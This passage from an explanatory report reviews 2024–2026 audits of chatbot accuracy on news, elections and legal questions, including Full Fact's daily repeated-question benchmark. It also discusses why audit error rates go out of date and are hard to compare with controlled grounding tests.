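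German broadcaster DW's page *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. They don't seem to have published another round yet, but other groups ran related audits in 2026.

In February 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI audited six chatbots on questions drawn from same-day stories on six regional BBC services. Only the US and Canada service publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, led by English Wikipedia. The chatbots did worse on questions from the Hindi service. An English page may give different figures from the Hindi story behind a question, so a chatbot that copies the page exactly can still answer incorrectly. A test that supplies the documents would not detect this retrieval failure.

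In another 2026 audit, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of those same answers contained a factual error.

### Asking the same questions every day

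These audits mostly record what a product did at a particular time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. At one response per question per day, that is about 1,540 responses per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, came out in 2026. Staff annotated the responses by hand, using benchmark answers they had prepared and five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and not spreading misinformation.

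Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. However, they sometimes gave outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several also presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. The report's overview doesn't give an overall error rate.

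This benchmark tests factuality, not adherence to supplied facts. Nobody gave the chatbots a document to follow, and Full Fact judged whether their answers were accurate and up to date. A chatbot might find an official page about the rules in England and present them as the rules for the whole UK. That would be a misreading if the page made clear that it covered only England. But if the page didn't mention the other nations, the chatbot may have followed it faithfully and still misled a reader in Scotland.

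The consistency criterion tests reliability. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the project's main page, defines it as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone words the question differently. This matters because a patient who gets conflicting answers on different days has good reason to distrust both.

Besides chance, an answer can change from day to day because the search returns different pages or the company has updated the product. The right answer may also have changed, in which case a chatbot that keeps giving the old answer is wrong. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate random variation from these other causes, since the product and the web are less likely to change over such a short time.

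In an earlier trial, Full Fact staff compared chatbots' answers about false claims before and after the charity published its own fact checks. This comparison helps separate failures of search from failures of reading. Before publication, a chatbot might not have been able to find a reliable source. Afterwards one was on the web, so a remaining error meant that the chatbot had either missed it or not followed it. The chatbots made dozens of major errors in the trial, including some new ones after the fact checks appeared. Without a record of the pages each chatbot read, an outsider still can't tell whether it missed the fact check or didn't follow it.

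### What controlled tests miss

Some failures arise only in the whole product, so a test of the model alone would not find them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. Each step sounds sensible, but together they would remove the citation from the claims that a lawyer most needs to check.

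Audits also show more directly the harm that errors can cause. A New York lawyer faced sanctions after filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The British consumer group Which? found that AI tools gave the wrong annual limit for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, and a saver who relies on such an answer could pay in too much. Even when a research tool's answers are correct, a lawyer who can't trust them has to check every claim and citation, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

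The questions in an audit are more realistic than those in most benchmarks, but they aren't necessarily typical. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and warn that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. Only the companies know what their users ask. A clinic can avoid this problem by sampling questions from its own chatbot's logs.

The rates measured in an audit also go out of date quickly. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and the models behind all these products have changed several times since 2024. The legal results are still good evidence that adding a search system doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but they aren't evidence of how often Lexis+ AI hallucinates today.

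Graders can also miss errors. The legal audit counts a response as correct if everything in it is true, even when it answers only part of the question, so it doesn't treat many omissions as errors. An expert can overlook a false statement that sounds right, and a second expert may overlook the same one.

None of these rates can be compared directly with the controlled results. *HalluHard* comes closest, but it scores single claims, while the legal audit scores whole responses and counts misgrounded and false ones together. FACTS Grounding also scores whole responses, but only against the supplied document. For a fair comparison, auditors would have to save the text the model received and grade each response twice, once for whether it is faithful to that text and once for whether it is true.
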